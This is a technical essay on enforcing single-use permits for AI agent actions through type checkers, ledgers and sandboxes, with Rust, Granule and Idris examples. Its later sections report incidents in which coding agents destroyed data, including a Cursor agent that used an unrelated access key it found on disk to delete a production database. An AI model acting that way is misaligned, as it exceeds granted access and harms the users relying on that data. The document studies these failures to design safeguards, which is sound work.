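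Designers of access-control systems had to decide where to count uses. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, 2007) presents a system for permissions such as opening a door once. A person who wants access sends a formal proof that their digitally signed credentials satisfy the door's policy. The proofs use a version of linear logic that Garg, Bauer and colleagues had developed for permissions that run out, described in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*.

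A linear proof checker prevents a credential from being used twice within a single proof, just as a linear type checker does for a permit within a program. But someone could easily copy a signed credential and use the copies in many separate proofs, each correct by itself. Bowers and colleagues concluded that checking proofs one by one could never prevent this, so each of their consumable credentials names a ratifier, a server that tracks the credential's uses and must approve each one.

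They also had to decide when a credential counts as used. Consuming it during the search for a proof would waste credentials, because most attempts fail. Consuming it when the door checks the proof would mean that the same proof could be valid one minute and invalid the next. They chose to consume it after the proof is complete but before the door checks it. They also borrowed techniques from contract signing so that a failure partway through wouldn't waste a credential. For example, a person buying a movie ticket shouldn't lose the money if the theater's promise of a seat falls through.

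In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning later replaced the separate ratifiers with a central database, which is faster. A verifier first checks the proof in linear logic. When the user then opens the file, the system looks up all the use-once certificates in the proof and marks them as consumed in one indivisible step.

### What the type checker adds to a ledger

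Supporters of static checking can argue that a ledger works better with a type checker, even though they can't move the count into the agent program. Morgenstern and colleagues made this argument about systems that track single use only at run time. In such a system, the tools that build and check proofs don't account for consumption, so a proof can look correct and then fail at the last moment because it uses a credential twice.

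With only a ledger, the retry program would stop with the task half finished, and the model would have to write another program to recover. The AppWorld runs suggest that recovery is when agents delete the wrong data or order the wrong product, and a ledger of past calls catches only repetitions. Recovery also often fails. In a test by Xu and colleagues with 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed only nine after a plain refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they replanned based on the reasons for the refusal. Rejecting the retry program before it runs avoids the need for recovery.

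The type checker also has information that a run-time monitor lacks. Agenra's monitor has to select a permission with no information about the agent's next call. A typed program specifies the permit for each call, and its code already contains the later calls. If each permit's type also states which files it covers, the checker can find a bad choice of permit before the program deletes anything.

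### A ledger that mints permits

The two methods fit together if the ledger controls how many permits exist and the type checker controls what each program does with them. The ledger creates one record when the user confirms a payment, and the harness mints one permit for that record. In the Rust interface, the permit's private field holds the number of the record:

```
pub struct PayPermit { record: RecordId }

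pub fn pay(permit: PayPermit, to: &Account, amount: u64)
    -> Result<Receipt, Error>
{
    let key = ledger::prepare(permit.record, to, amount)?;
    let receipt = bank::send(to, amount, key)?;
    ledger::commit(permit.record, &receipt)?;
    Ok(receipt)
}
```

A question mark in Rust makes the function stop and return an error if the step fails. The `prepare` step fails unless the record is in the issued state and the payment matches what the user confirmed. If `send` times out, the record stays in the prepared state, and the agent program no longer has a permit to retry with.

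When the program ends, the harness consults the ledger before it runs the next one:

| State of the record | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Issued | mints a new permit for the same record |
| Prepared | sends the request again with the same key, and mints no permit |
| Committed | reports the receipt to the model, and mints no permit |

Suppose the first program's payment timed out and the model writes a second program that calls `pay`. The harness has no permit to give it, so the program doesn't type-check and the model gets an error message. Only the ledger can keep the count, but the program is still rejected before it runs. AeonBox, whose harness tracks sessions from one agent program to the next, already does something similar for private data.

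Each half catches faults that the other misses or catches too late:

| Fault | Type checker alone | Ledger alone |
|---|---|---|
| One program tries to pay twice | rejects the program before it runs | blocks the second payment partway through |
| A new program repeats an earlier payment | accepts it if the harness mints another permit | blocks the payment |
| A restore brings back a spent permit | doesn't detect it | blocks the payment |
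| A program pays the wrong supplier | accepts it | blocks the payment, because it doesn't match the confirmation |
| A crash leaves a payment unresolved | can't resolve it | resolves it if the receiver honors the key |
| The user confirms the same payment twice | accepts both payments | accepts both payments |

Neither half catches the fault in the last row, which is likely to occur. After a timeout, an agent may ask the user to approve the payment again. The ledger treats a new confirmation as a new authorization, and a user who approves nearly every permission prompt will probably approve this one too. The harness can at least check the ledger before it shows the prompt and warn the user that an earlier $500 payment to the same supplier is still unresolved.

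## Which legitimate programs the checker refuses

A ledger blocks a payment only when an agent tries to make it a second time. A type checker has to decide before the program runs, so it also rejects some programs that would never have made a payment twice. After each of these rejections, the model has to try again. Most of them follow a few patterns, and programmers know how to rewrite the code for each one, though the rewrite usually has some drawback.

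### Two conditions that never hold together

Suppose an urgent payment should go out before the deletion and any other payment after it:

```
if urgent:
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
delete(d, "report.tmp")
if not urgent:
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

This program pays once, whether or not the payment is urgent, but an affine checker rejects it. One branch of the first conditional consumes `p`, so the checker treats `p` as used when it reaches the second `pay`. It doesn't compare the two conditions, so it doesn't rule out a run in which `urgent` is true the first time and false the second. A linear checker rejects the program earlier, at the first conditional, because only one of its branches consumes `p`.

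The checker is sometimes right to reject a program like this. If the program called `is_urgent()` in both places instead of storing the answer, the answer could change between the calls, and the supplier could receive $1,000. The checker rejects both versions, which look almost the same.

The simplest remedy is to test the condition once:

```
if urgent:
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
    delete(d, "report.tmp")
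else:
    delete(d, "report.tmp")
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

However, the code between the two payments now appears twice. This hardly matters for one line, but a program with several such conditions would need a copy for every combination of them, or a function for the shared code.

A program can also keep the permit in a slot that may be empty. In Rust:

```
let mut slot = Some(p);
if urgent {
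    if let Some(permit) = slot.take() { pay(permit, supplier, 500); }
}
delete(d, "report.tmp");
if !urgent {
    if let Some(permit) = slot.take() { pay(permit, supplier, 500); }
}
```

The method `take` removes the permit and leaves the slot empty, so the program still can't pay twice. But the checker no longer reports the attempt. The retry program would also compile if written this way, and its second payment would silently do nothing. The check now happens at run time instead of compile time, so the model doesn't get the error message that would have revealed a mistake in its plan.

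### Why no checker accepts every safe program

A more sophisticated checker could compare the two conditions, but it would still reject other safe programs. Consider this one, in which `compute` stands for any code that uses no permits:

```
pay(p, supplier, 500)
compute()
pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

The program pays twice if `compute` finishes and once if it runs forever. A checker that was always right would have to determine whether any given piece of code finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

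Restricting agents to programs that always finish wouldn't help. Suppose `n` is a number that arrives at run time and `test` is some calculation that always finishes:

```
if test(n):
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

This program is safe only if no number passes the test. To accept such programs exactly when they are safe, the checker would have to determine, for every possible test, whether any number passes, and no program can do that.

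A type system is complete if it never rejects a safe program. According to the University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011), for almost any property worth checking, no checker can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish. Designers of modern languages give up completeness, hoping that unnecessary rejections are rare and easy to work around.

The designers of a language still choose which safe programs to reject. Austral rejects this one:

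```
again = true
while again:
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
    again = false
```

A compiler could prove that the loop runs only once, but Austral's doesn't try. borretti.me's *How Austral's Linear Type Checker Works* explains that such cases are endless, and each would need its own special rule, which someone would have to maintain and which could interact with the others in unexpected ways. Without these special rules, Austral's rules fit on a page, and the checker is only 600 lines of code. A small checker suits an agent harness, where the checker is part of the trusted code, and a model can learn a page of rules more easily than a long list of exceptions.

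### Deleting every log older than 30 days

Loops cause trouble even when nobody disputes how often they run. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every log older than 30 days, and the harness supplies a single permit, `d`:

```
for file in list("logs"):
    if age(file) > 30:
        delete(d, file)
```

The checker is right to reject this program, since one permit allows one deletion. But it would also reject the same loop if the folder contained only one old log. Rust accepts a version with a `break` after `delete`, because the program leaves the loop before it can use `d` again. Austral is stricter and doesn't allow any loop to consume a variable from outside it.

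To delete many files, the program needs many permits. The harness can list the folder, work out the age of each log and mint one permit per old log, with the path in a private field. The function `delete` then takes its path from the permit:

```
pub fn run(permits: Vec<DeletePermit>) {
    for permit in permits {
        delete(permit);
    }
}
```

`Vec` is Rust's type for lists of any length. Each iteration takes a permit out of the list and consumes it. The loop also consumes the list, so a second loop over `permits` wouldn't compile.

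The type `Vec<DeletePermit>` is the same for 4 permits as for 4,000, so the checker can't limit the number of deletions. The limit comes from the harness. If it finds 40 old logs, the guarantees are as follows:

| Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|
| The program uses no permit twice | the type checker |
| It makes at most 40 deletions | the type checker, plus a harness that mints 40 permits |
| It deletes only old logs | the harness, which chooses the paths |
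| It deletes all 40 | none, because the program may drop permits |

With a linear list, the program would have to consume every permit. If the library had no `discard` function, any run that finished normally would have used all 40 permits.

This approach leaves more work to trusted code. If the harness calculates ages wrongly, it will issue valid permits for the wrong files. The harness could instead offer a function `delete_older_than(permit, folder, days)`, which needs only one permit because the loop is inside the library. But the library would need a separate function for every bulk operation a user might want.

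### Reading a permit without using it up

Suppose the agent should keep any log that mentions an unresolved incident. It must read the path in each permit to decide, but strict linear rules count reading as a use. According to *Deriving Distributive Laws for Graded Linear Types* (2021), even checking which of several variants a value is counts as a use in Granule, a research language whose types count uses.

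One remedy, which Khan's budgets and AeonBox's sessions already use, is for each function to return a new value in place of the one it has consumed. Tov and Pucella (2010), in *Practical Affine Types*, demonstrate this in Alms, a language similar to OCaml but with affine types. Their example is a graphics library with a drawing surface that the program must set up in a certain order. Every function consumes the surface and returns a new one, which the program can store under the old name:

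```
let surface = setChooser surface in
let surface = setRenderer surface in
...
```

The method works, but it clutters the code. Even a function that measures the length of a list has to return the list along with the length.

Borrowing avoids the clutter. The program lends out a reference to the permit, which other code can read and copy but not consume, and the compiler ensures that no reference remains in use once the program has consumed the permit. In Rust, a method `path` that only borrows the permit is enough for the log task:

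```
for permit in permits {
    if !mentions_incident(permit.path()) {
        delete(permit);
    }
}
```

But borrowing leads to rejections of its own:

```
let name = permit.path();
delete(permit);
println!("deleted {}", name);
```

This program uses the permit once and then prints the name of the file. Rust rejects it because `name` still refers to text inside the permit, which no longer exists after the second line. Copying the text first with `permit.path().to_owned()` fixes this. The copy takes very little time or memory, but the model has to interpret a memory error in a program whose logic is correct.

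### Functions that hold a permit

A program can put a payment into a function and call it later:

```
let pay_now = || pay(p, supplier, 500);
```

The permit appears once in the definition of `pay_now`, but calling the function twice would use the permit twice, so the function must be single-use too. Rust infers this because the function gives away a value it has captured. Such a function implements only the `FnOnce` trait, and calling it consumes it. Jane Street's extension of OCaml has a mode called `once` for the same purpose.

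Safe programs fail here when a library doesn't promise to call a function only once. Suppose a library lets the program register a function to run when a manager approves an invoice:

```
invoice.on_approval(|| pay(p, supplier, 500));
```

Rust rejects a callback that uses up a permit if the type of `on_approval` requires a function that can run repeatedly, even if a manager can approve an invoice only once and the library's documentation says so. The best remedy is to change that type to `FnOnce`. The compiler then also checks that the library doesn't call the function twice. If the library can't be changed, the program can put the permit in a slot, provided the library accepts functions that change their own data.

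When the harness pauses an agent program for a tool call, the rest of the program is its continuation, which is also a function that may hold permits. If the harness resumed the continuation twice, any later payment would happen twice. OCaml 5 catches a second resumption only at run time. *Affect* (van Rooij and Krebbers, 2025) presents a type system that catches it before the program runs by treating continuations as affine functions, and proves in Coq that the system is sound. A program that retrieves a stored continuation has to put another value in its place, much as `take` leaves the slot empty.

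It can be useful for a planning agent to pause at a choice, resume with one answer, resume again with the other, and keep the better result. Affect allows this for operations the programmer has marked as repeatable, but only if the rest of the program holds nothing single-use. An agent comparing two plans therefore couldn't hold a payment permit at the point where the plans diverge, even if only one of them involved a payment.

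Sharing a permit between agents causes a similar problem. Suppose two sub-agents wait for different events, and whichever event comes first should trigger the payment. Both need the permit, but the checker won't let the program give it to both. Khan lists this among the valid programs that an affine budget excludes, along with recursive agents that spend at every level and tasks that would like to commit money only later. For such cases, Khan's library includes a shared pool that uses a lock and checks each request at run time. When four sub-agents drew on one pool, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, a split that would have been hard to predict. Each reservation from the pool is still affine, so a sub-agent can't use it twice.

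### Library functions that copy or drop values

General-purpose libraries contain many functions that work on values of any type, such as functions for sorting a list or picking its largest element. Their authors usually had ordinary values in mind, which a function can copy and drop freely. Even taking the first permit from a list can fail:

```
delete(permits[0]);
```

Rust rejects this line because `permits[0]` would move the permit out and leave a hole in the list. The program has to call `permits.remove(0)` instead, which takes the permit out and closes the gap. The same indexing is allowed on a list of numbers because it copies the number.

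To determine which functions may handle permits, the checker must track which types allow copying and dropping. *Soundly Handling Linearity* (2023) describes how a language can treat these as two operations, `dup` and `drop`, that ordinary types support and linear types don't. The type of a function that copies its argument must then include a `dup` requirement. In Quill, the language of *The Best of Both Worlds* (2016), a function that uses its argument exactly once works for both ordinary and linear values, so programmers don't need to write it twice.

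The checker looks only at a function's type, so it refuses a program that passes a single-use value to a library function whose type requires copyable values, even if that call would never copy the value. Someone then has to rewrite the function or loosen its type, and in a harness that means changing trusted code.

Linear types make the checker refuse more legitimate programs than affine types do, because they also forbid dropping a value. Ovadia's *Beyond RAII* calls one example the container problem. When a program finishes with a container, the compiler normally disposes of it and its contents, but it can't do so if the contents are linear. Ovadia's solution in the Vale language is to let a program drop a container only if it could drop the contents. The *Proposal* to add linear types to Mojo, another programming language, lists more complicated declarations for some generic functions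 as the main drawback. Mojo has since adopted linear types, but few programs use them, according to a later reply in the same discussion.

### Exceptions and early exits

A program that stops early leaves permits unused. This one is sensible:

```
if balance(account) < 500:
    return "not enough money"
pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

An affine checker accepts a program that returns without using the permit `p`, but a linear checker requires a call to `discard(p)` before the `return`. A program with several permits and several exits can need many of these calls.

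Exceptions are harder to handle because almost any line can raise one, and the program then jumps to an error handler that may be far away. Suppose `pay` never raises an exception but `check` may:

```
try:
    check(invoice)
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
on error:
    pay(p, deposit_account, 500)
```

This program is safe because the error handler runs only if `check` fails, when the permit is still unused. But if someone added a line after the first payment and that line failed, the handler would pay again. A checker that doesn't track which lines can fail has to assume that `p` has been used by the time the handler starts, even if the permit is affine.

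The program passes if `check` returns true or false instead of raising an exception:

```
if check(invoice):
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
else:
    pay(p, deposit_account, 500)
```

The failure is now an ordinary branch that the checker can follow. Rust handles most errors this way. borretti.me's *Linear Types and Exceptions* points out that the method becomes tedious when applied everywhere, because even addition can fail if the result is too large.

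For values that a program must not lose, exceptions also break the guarantee of linear types. If a program opens a file and an exception occurs before the line that closes it, every variable in the code has its one use, yet the file stays open. Language designers have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| End the whole program at any exception | one failed step ends the task |
| Return errors as ordinary values | the program must deal with every possible failure |
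| Pass unused linear values to the error handler | different lines may leave different values, so the handler must allow for each case |
| Use affine types and clean up unused values automatically | the compiler no longer notices a forgotten value |

In *A Theory of Substructural Types and Control*, Tov and Pucella describe a more general type system that records which code may jump away or run again. They proved that the programs it accepts never wrongly drop or duplicate a value waiting to be used. In Linear Haskell, a library can provide the guarantee instead. Tweag (2020), a software company, describes a `run` function that tracks open resources and releases any that remain when an exception occurs.

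Making payment permits affine is enough, because losing a permit can't cause a payment. For AeonBox's sessions, the harness would also have to keep its own copy of each session in case an exception destroyed it, much as Tweag's `run` function keeps track of resources. No remedy is complete, because, as Ovadia notes, a program can still exit before meeting a linear obligation.

### Getting the permit back after a failure

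Suppose the bank refuses a payment because the account number is wrong. No money has moved, and the program would like to correct the number and try again, but its permit is gone. The library can solve this by returning the permit when a payment fails:

```
match pay(p, wrong_account, 500):
    Paid(receipt):  done(receipt)
    Failed(p2):     pay(p2, right_account, 500)
```

The checker accepts this program. The first call consumes `p` and the second consumes `p2`, which exists only if the first payment failed.

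The pattern is unsafe if `Failed` also covers timeouts, because the program could then get a permit back for a payment that went through. It would have the same fault as the retry program, but the checker would accept it because the types are correct. The mistake is in trusted code that treats a timeout as a failed payment.

The function should therefore have three possible results: paid, refused and unknown. Only a refusal returns the permit:

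| What the library observes | Result | Returns the permit? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount exceeds the permit's limit, so it sends nothing | refused | yes |
| It can't connect to the bank, so it sends nothing | refused | yes |
| The bank gives a definite and final refusal | refused | yes |
| No answer arrives in time | unknown | no |
| The connection breaks after the library has sent the request | unknown | no |
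| The bank reports an internal error | unknown, unless the bank guarantees that no money moved | no |

In a harness with a ledger, `pay` must also reset the record to the issued state before it returns the permit. Otherwise the ledger would block the second attempt.

Khan's budget library is more cautious and refunds nothing after a failed model call. Some failed calls probably cost nothing, so this wastes part of the budget. Even without an error, a refund can be too large if the program cancels a reply while the model is still writing it, because the provider's final usage report may never arrive and the refund would be based on incomplete figures.

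### Permission for three deletions

If a user allows three deletions, the harness can issue three permits, but the program must then track them under three names. Some type systems let the program use one permit several times. In bounded linear logic, according to *Functional Ownership through Fractional Uniqueness* (2023), the limit on uses can be a polynomial, so it can depend on the size of the input.

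Graded types extend this idea by attaching a number or a range to a type. Marshall and Orchard (2022), in *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat*, explain how Granule writes them:

| Type | Uses |
|---|---|
| `DeletePermit` | exactly one |
| `DeletePermit [3]` | exactly three |
| `DeletePermit [0..1]` | at most one |
| `DeletePermit [0..3]` | at most three |

The third row is an affine permit, for which Idris 2 and Linear Haskell have no multiplicity.

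Suppose an agent program receives a permit `d` of type `DeletePermit [0..3]`. If the disk is full, it deletes two old logs, and in either case it deletes a third:

```
if disk_full:
    delete(d, "a.log")
    delete(d, "b.log")
delete(d, "c.log")
```

The checker works out a range for each part and adds them up:

```
if the disk is full                2
otherwise                          0
the conditional as a whole         0..2
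the last line                      1
total                              0..2 + 1  =  1..3
```

The range 1..3 lies within 0..3, so the program passes. Adding another deletion at the end would change the range to 2..4, and the checker would reject the program because it might delete four files. With the type `DeletePermit [3]`, the checker would reject even the original program, because it sometimes deletes only one file.

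Correlated conditions still cause unnecessary rejections. Suppose a program checks once whether the disk is full, deletes three files if it is, and later deletes three others if it wasn't. The program never deletes more than three files, but the checker adds 0..3 to 0..3 and gets 0..6, so it rejects the program if the limit is three.

All three deletions pass the same permit to the library, so the permit's ledger record must allow three uses. The harness must also keep programs from marking a single-use value as reusable. Marshall and Orchard describe a related fault in which a program creates a communication channel, declares that it may use the result twice, and tries to receive two messages. Granule creates only one channel, which carries only one message, so the program waits forever for the second. Marshall and Orchard fixed this by forbidding the declaration for functions that create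 such channels. A function that creates permits would need the same restriction.

The number of uses doesn't have to be fixed when someone writes the program. Granule also has indexed types, which can include the length of a list. Marshall and Orchard use one in a function that sends every element of a list over a channel. The same pattern works for deletions:

```
deleteAll : ∀ {n : Nat} . DeletePermit [n] → Vec n Path → ()
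deleteAll [d] Nil         = ()
deleteAll [d] (Cons f fs) = let () = delete d f in deleteAll [d] fs
```

The first line defines the function's inputs as a permit with exactly `n` uses and a list of exactly `n` paths, for any number `n`. The second line handles an empty list, where `n` is 0 and the function doesn't use the permit. The third handles a list made up of a first path `f` and the remaining paths `fs`. The function uses the permit once for `f` and `n − 1` times for `fs`, or `n` times in total.

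For the old logs, the harness could list the files at run time, find 40 and call `deleteAll` with a permit for 40 uses. The checker doesn't need the number 40 in advance, because it has verified that the number of uses matches the length of the list for a list of any length. Since values in Granule are linear by default, the function must also use each path exactly once, so it can't apply all 40 uses to the first file. A run of `deleteAll` that finishes normally therefore can't have skipped a file, which the Rust list doesn't guarantee.

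Requiring an exact count makes programs less flexible. An agent that decides which logs to keep may make fewer than `n` deletions, so its permit needs the type `DeletePermit [0..n]`, and the program must account for the paths it doesn't delete. Rust can do some of this counting with arrays, since the type `[DeletePermit; 3]` holds exactly three permits. But a Rust array's length must be known at compile time, so the program has to use an ordinary list unless the harness counts the logs before compiling it.

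## What a single use of a value guarantees about the outside world

A type checker can verify that `deleteAll` calls `delete` once for each of 40 paths, but not that those calls delete the 40 old logs and nothing else. One of the paths might lead to a folder of invoices, or `delete` might remove a log's backups along with the log.

The soundness theorem is about values: in any run of an accepted program, the program consumes each permit at most once. The user's wish is about harm. The supplier's $500 should leave the account at most once, and the invoices shouldn't disappear at all. Getting from the theorem to the wish takes four assumptions:

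1. Every route to the effect requires a permit.
2. The library function does only what it declares.
3. The permit names the right object.
4. No other operation has the same result.

If any of these assumptions is false, a program can pass the check and still do the damage. A ledger depends on the same assumptions, because it records only the operations that pass through it.

### Other ways to lose a file

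Suppose the harness requires a permit for `delete` but treats `write` and `move` as harmless. Neither of these lines then needs a permit:

```
write("report.tmp", "")
move("draft.tmp", "report.tmp")
```

The first line empties `report.tmp`, and on many systems the second replaces it with another file. Either way, the old report is gone and the program still has its delete permit. The developer therefore has to sort the library's functions by what they can destroy rather than by name. `write` could refuse to touch existing files, but an agent that edits documents has to overwrite them, so it may be better for the harness to save the old version first.

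Databases have the same problem. A customer of the hosting company Railway accidentally ran `DROP SCHEMA` with the `CASCADE` option, which deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer asked Railway to recover the data from its snapshots. Railway replied that its safeguards were for deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, and that this was a very different case.

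A function can also destroy more than its name suggests. The command `git worktree remove` deletes an extra working copy of a project and fails if the copy contains modified or untracked files. But Lasn found in *Agent Git worktrees eat your disk; residue-cli clears safe ones* that it silently deletes any file on the project's ignore list, such as a settings file or a local database. If a harness wrapped this command in a function that takes one permit, the type would correctly describe the number of calls but not what each call destroys.

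An agent often runs the right operation on the wrong object. Willison (2025) quotes the command with which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last argument is the user's home directory. A permit for a single use of `rm` would have allowed the deletion of all four directories. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar mistake. Claude was testing whether a cleanup script would refuse to delete important folders. The script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's own cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory.

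### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss of its production database, which its customers rely on, to April 24, 2026. The founder, Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, looked for an access key, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

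The agent sent one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups disappeared too, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who came to pick up cars. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Nobody disputes that the agent sent the request, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

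Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the single call but differs from Crane's account on key access and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway key had full access. Abdelwahab answered that keys could be limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious, so the key used here had access to the whole account. Crane also believed the backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps further backups at another site.

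Railway recovered all the data. Crane had waited more than 30 hours to learn whether that was possible, but Crane and Railway's chief executive both say in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

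A limit of one use wouldn't have helped, since the agent deleted the volume only once. A complete affine interface would still have stopped the deletion, because nobody had authorized it and the harness would have had no permit to give. But the agent didn't go through any such interface. It used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, with a key it had found on the disk. This violated the assumption that every route to the effect requires a permit.

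That assumption would have held only if the harness had kept the key from the agent and blocked its direct network access. With those restrictions, a reusable capability limited to staging would have prevented the deletion as well as a permit would. The incident therefore supports restricting an agent's access more than it supports counting uses.

Counting uses would matter more if the user had asked the agent to delete one staging volume. The harness would then have issued a permit, and the outcome would have depended on which volume the permit was for. The identifier in the request starts with `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production, so the harness would have had to look that up before issuing the permit.

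### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code for 11 repairs to software that analyzes historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another folder. These junctions pointed to the live files.

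The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't restore the contents because the cleanup had also destroyed Git's history on the same computer.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* describes one Python script that the agent wrote to remove the old copy. A single command was probably enough to start the script, which then made tens of thousands of separate deletions, but neither Centrum.cz nor TechRadar gives the number of commands. All of this comes from one Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

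Centrum.cz adds that the script had a guard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder, but that the guard didn't cover junctions. This is an easy mistake to make in Python. *os.walk always follows Windows junctions* (Holmquist, 2015) reports that Python's function for going through a folder tree enters junctions even when the option to follow links is off. Python's test for links also returns false for a junction. Python's own function for deleting a folder tree, `shutil.rmtree`, once followed junctions too, but it now treats them as links (Sun, 2021, *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*). The agent may have introduced the fault by writing its own version of a function that Python's developers had already fixed.

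Whether permits would have saved the live files depends on the trusted code. Suppose a program tries to delete everything it can find in the old copy:

| Interface | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| One permit for the whole folder, and the library follows junctions | 48,218 |
| One permit for the whole folder, and the library removes junctions without following them | 0 |
| 7,332 permits that work on any file | up to 7,332 |
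| 7,332 permits, each tied to one file in the test copy | 0 |
| One permit per file, from a harness whose own listing follows junctions | 48,218 |

A correct affine interface would have stopped the loss, but it would have had to recognize junctions, which a harness developer could overlook as easily as the agent did. In the first row, the library function does more than it declares. In the last row, the harness has issued valid permits for the wrong objects. In the actual incident, the script could call Python's deletion functions directly, so, as at PocketOS, deletion was possible without a permit.

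### Tying a permit to its object

In a language like Idris 2, the type of a permit can include the path it is for:

```
delete : (path : String) -> (1 permit : DeletePermit path) -> Unit
```

The path is then an index of the type. If the harness supplies a permit `d` of type `DeletePermit "report.tmp"`, the checker compares the two paths:

```
delete "report.tmp" d      -- accepted
delete "report.txt" d      -- rejected
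```

This works even for paths that are not known until the program runs. The harness can pass the program a path `f` along with a permit of type `DeletePermit f`, and the program can use the permit only on `f`. TACIT's file handles have a coarser index. Odersky and colleagues explain that a handle's type records which file-system capability it came from, but not which file it refers to. A permit indexed this way would work on any file in one granted folder.

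A refinement, the kind of logical condition that Aeon attaches to types, suits a range of acceptable values:

```
pay : (p : PayPermit) -> (to : Account)
      -> {amount : Int | amount <= limit p} -> Bool
```

If the type of `p` states that its limit is 500, the checker accepts a payment of 500 and rejects one of 50,000. When the amount comes from an invoice, the program has to compare it with the limit before paying. Mentioning `p` in a type doesn't use it up, but reading the limit from `p` at run time might, so the harness should also supply the limit as an ordinary number.

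Conditions on paths are less reliable. A refinement might require every path to start with `/work/test/`. The path `/work/test/../live/a.csv` meets that condition but leads out of the test folder, because `..` means "go up one level". ELBA leaves this kind of check to run time.

The Rust permits for old logs hold the path in a private field, so the agent program doesn't name a file and can't name the wrong one. Any language with private fields can do this. But permits for `report.tmp` and `draft.tmp` have the same type, so if a program uses one in place of the other, the type checker can't detect the mistake before the program deletes the wrong file.

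None of these methods helps if the harness has misunderstood the user and minted a permit for the wrong file.

### When a path changes between check and use

A path is a set of directions, and the operating system follows them afresh each time a program uses the path. Suppose `delete` checks that a file is inside the test folder before removing it:

1. The library looks up `/work/test/old/a.csv` and finds it inside the test folder.
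2. Another program replaces the folder `old` with a link to `/work/live`.
3. The library deletes `/work/test/old/a.csv`. The operating system follows the link and removes `/work/live/a.csv`.

The agent program used one permit once, for the path the harness had chosen, and a live file was still deleted. An index, a refinement and a private field all fail to prevent this because they tie the permit to the path. A better check would have found the junctions in the September incident, which were in place from the start, but here the check was correct when the library made it. The other program might belong to a second agent or be a process that an earlier agent program left running.

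Lasn's cleanup tool, residue-cli, repeats all its checks just before each removal and skips the folder if anything has changed. This helps a little by shortening the time between the last check and the deletion, but something can still change in that time.

A more thorough remedy is to hold on to the folder itself. The library opens the folder without following links and receives a handle, which keeps referring to the same folder even if someone changes the path. It checks the folder behind the handle and then deletes `a.csv` from that folder. The permit can store the handle in place of the full path:

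```
pub struct DeletePermit { folder: DirHandle, name: String }
```

Replacing `old` with a link now makes no difference. On Linux a small gap remains, because the final step still finds the file by name. If someone moves a different `a.csv` into the folder just before that step, Linux deletes that file instead, but the damage is limited to a folder the harness has checked.

Online services usually refer to things by identifiers, which are harder to redirect. If Railway never reuses a volume's identifier, a request that uses it can't reach another volume. But the volume's role can change, for example if someone connects a staging volume to the production system after the harness checks it and before the agent deletes it.

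### Commands that leave the typed language

Coding agents need to run other programs, such as compilers and Git. A harness could offer a function `run(permit, command)`, but the type checker treats the command only as text. The permit limits the agent to starting one program, but that program may delete any number of files and start other programs.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this limit in TACIT. Once a program starts an external command, the guarantee is only as strong as the list of permitted commands. They recommend listing specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the Scala build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. The sandbox matters even for `sbt`, because `sbt` runs Scala code from files in the project. An agent that can edit those files can make `sbt` do almost anything the user could do.

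A command's meaning can also change when one program passes it to another. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a PowerShell script that ChatGPT Codex wrote to remove Python's cache folders. The script passed the deletion to `cmd.exe`, an older Windows program for running commands, which interprets backslashes and quotation marks differently. This reduced the path to a single backslash, which Windows interprets as the top of the current drive, so the command deleted the contents of the user's F: drive. A permit tied to the correct path inside PowerShell would no longer have been tied to it once the path became part of a text for another program to interpret.

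An operating-system sandbox doesn't depend on the programming language. The operating system gives a process a list of folders it may change and hosts it may contact, and every program the process starts inherits the list. The system applies these limits when the deletion happens, to the file the path actually leads to, so neither a junction nor a late change to the path gets around them. If the live files had been read-only in the September incident, the script could still have deleted the 7,332 files in the test copy, but not the other 48,218.

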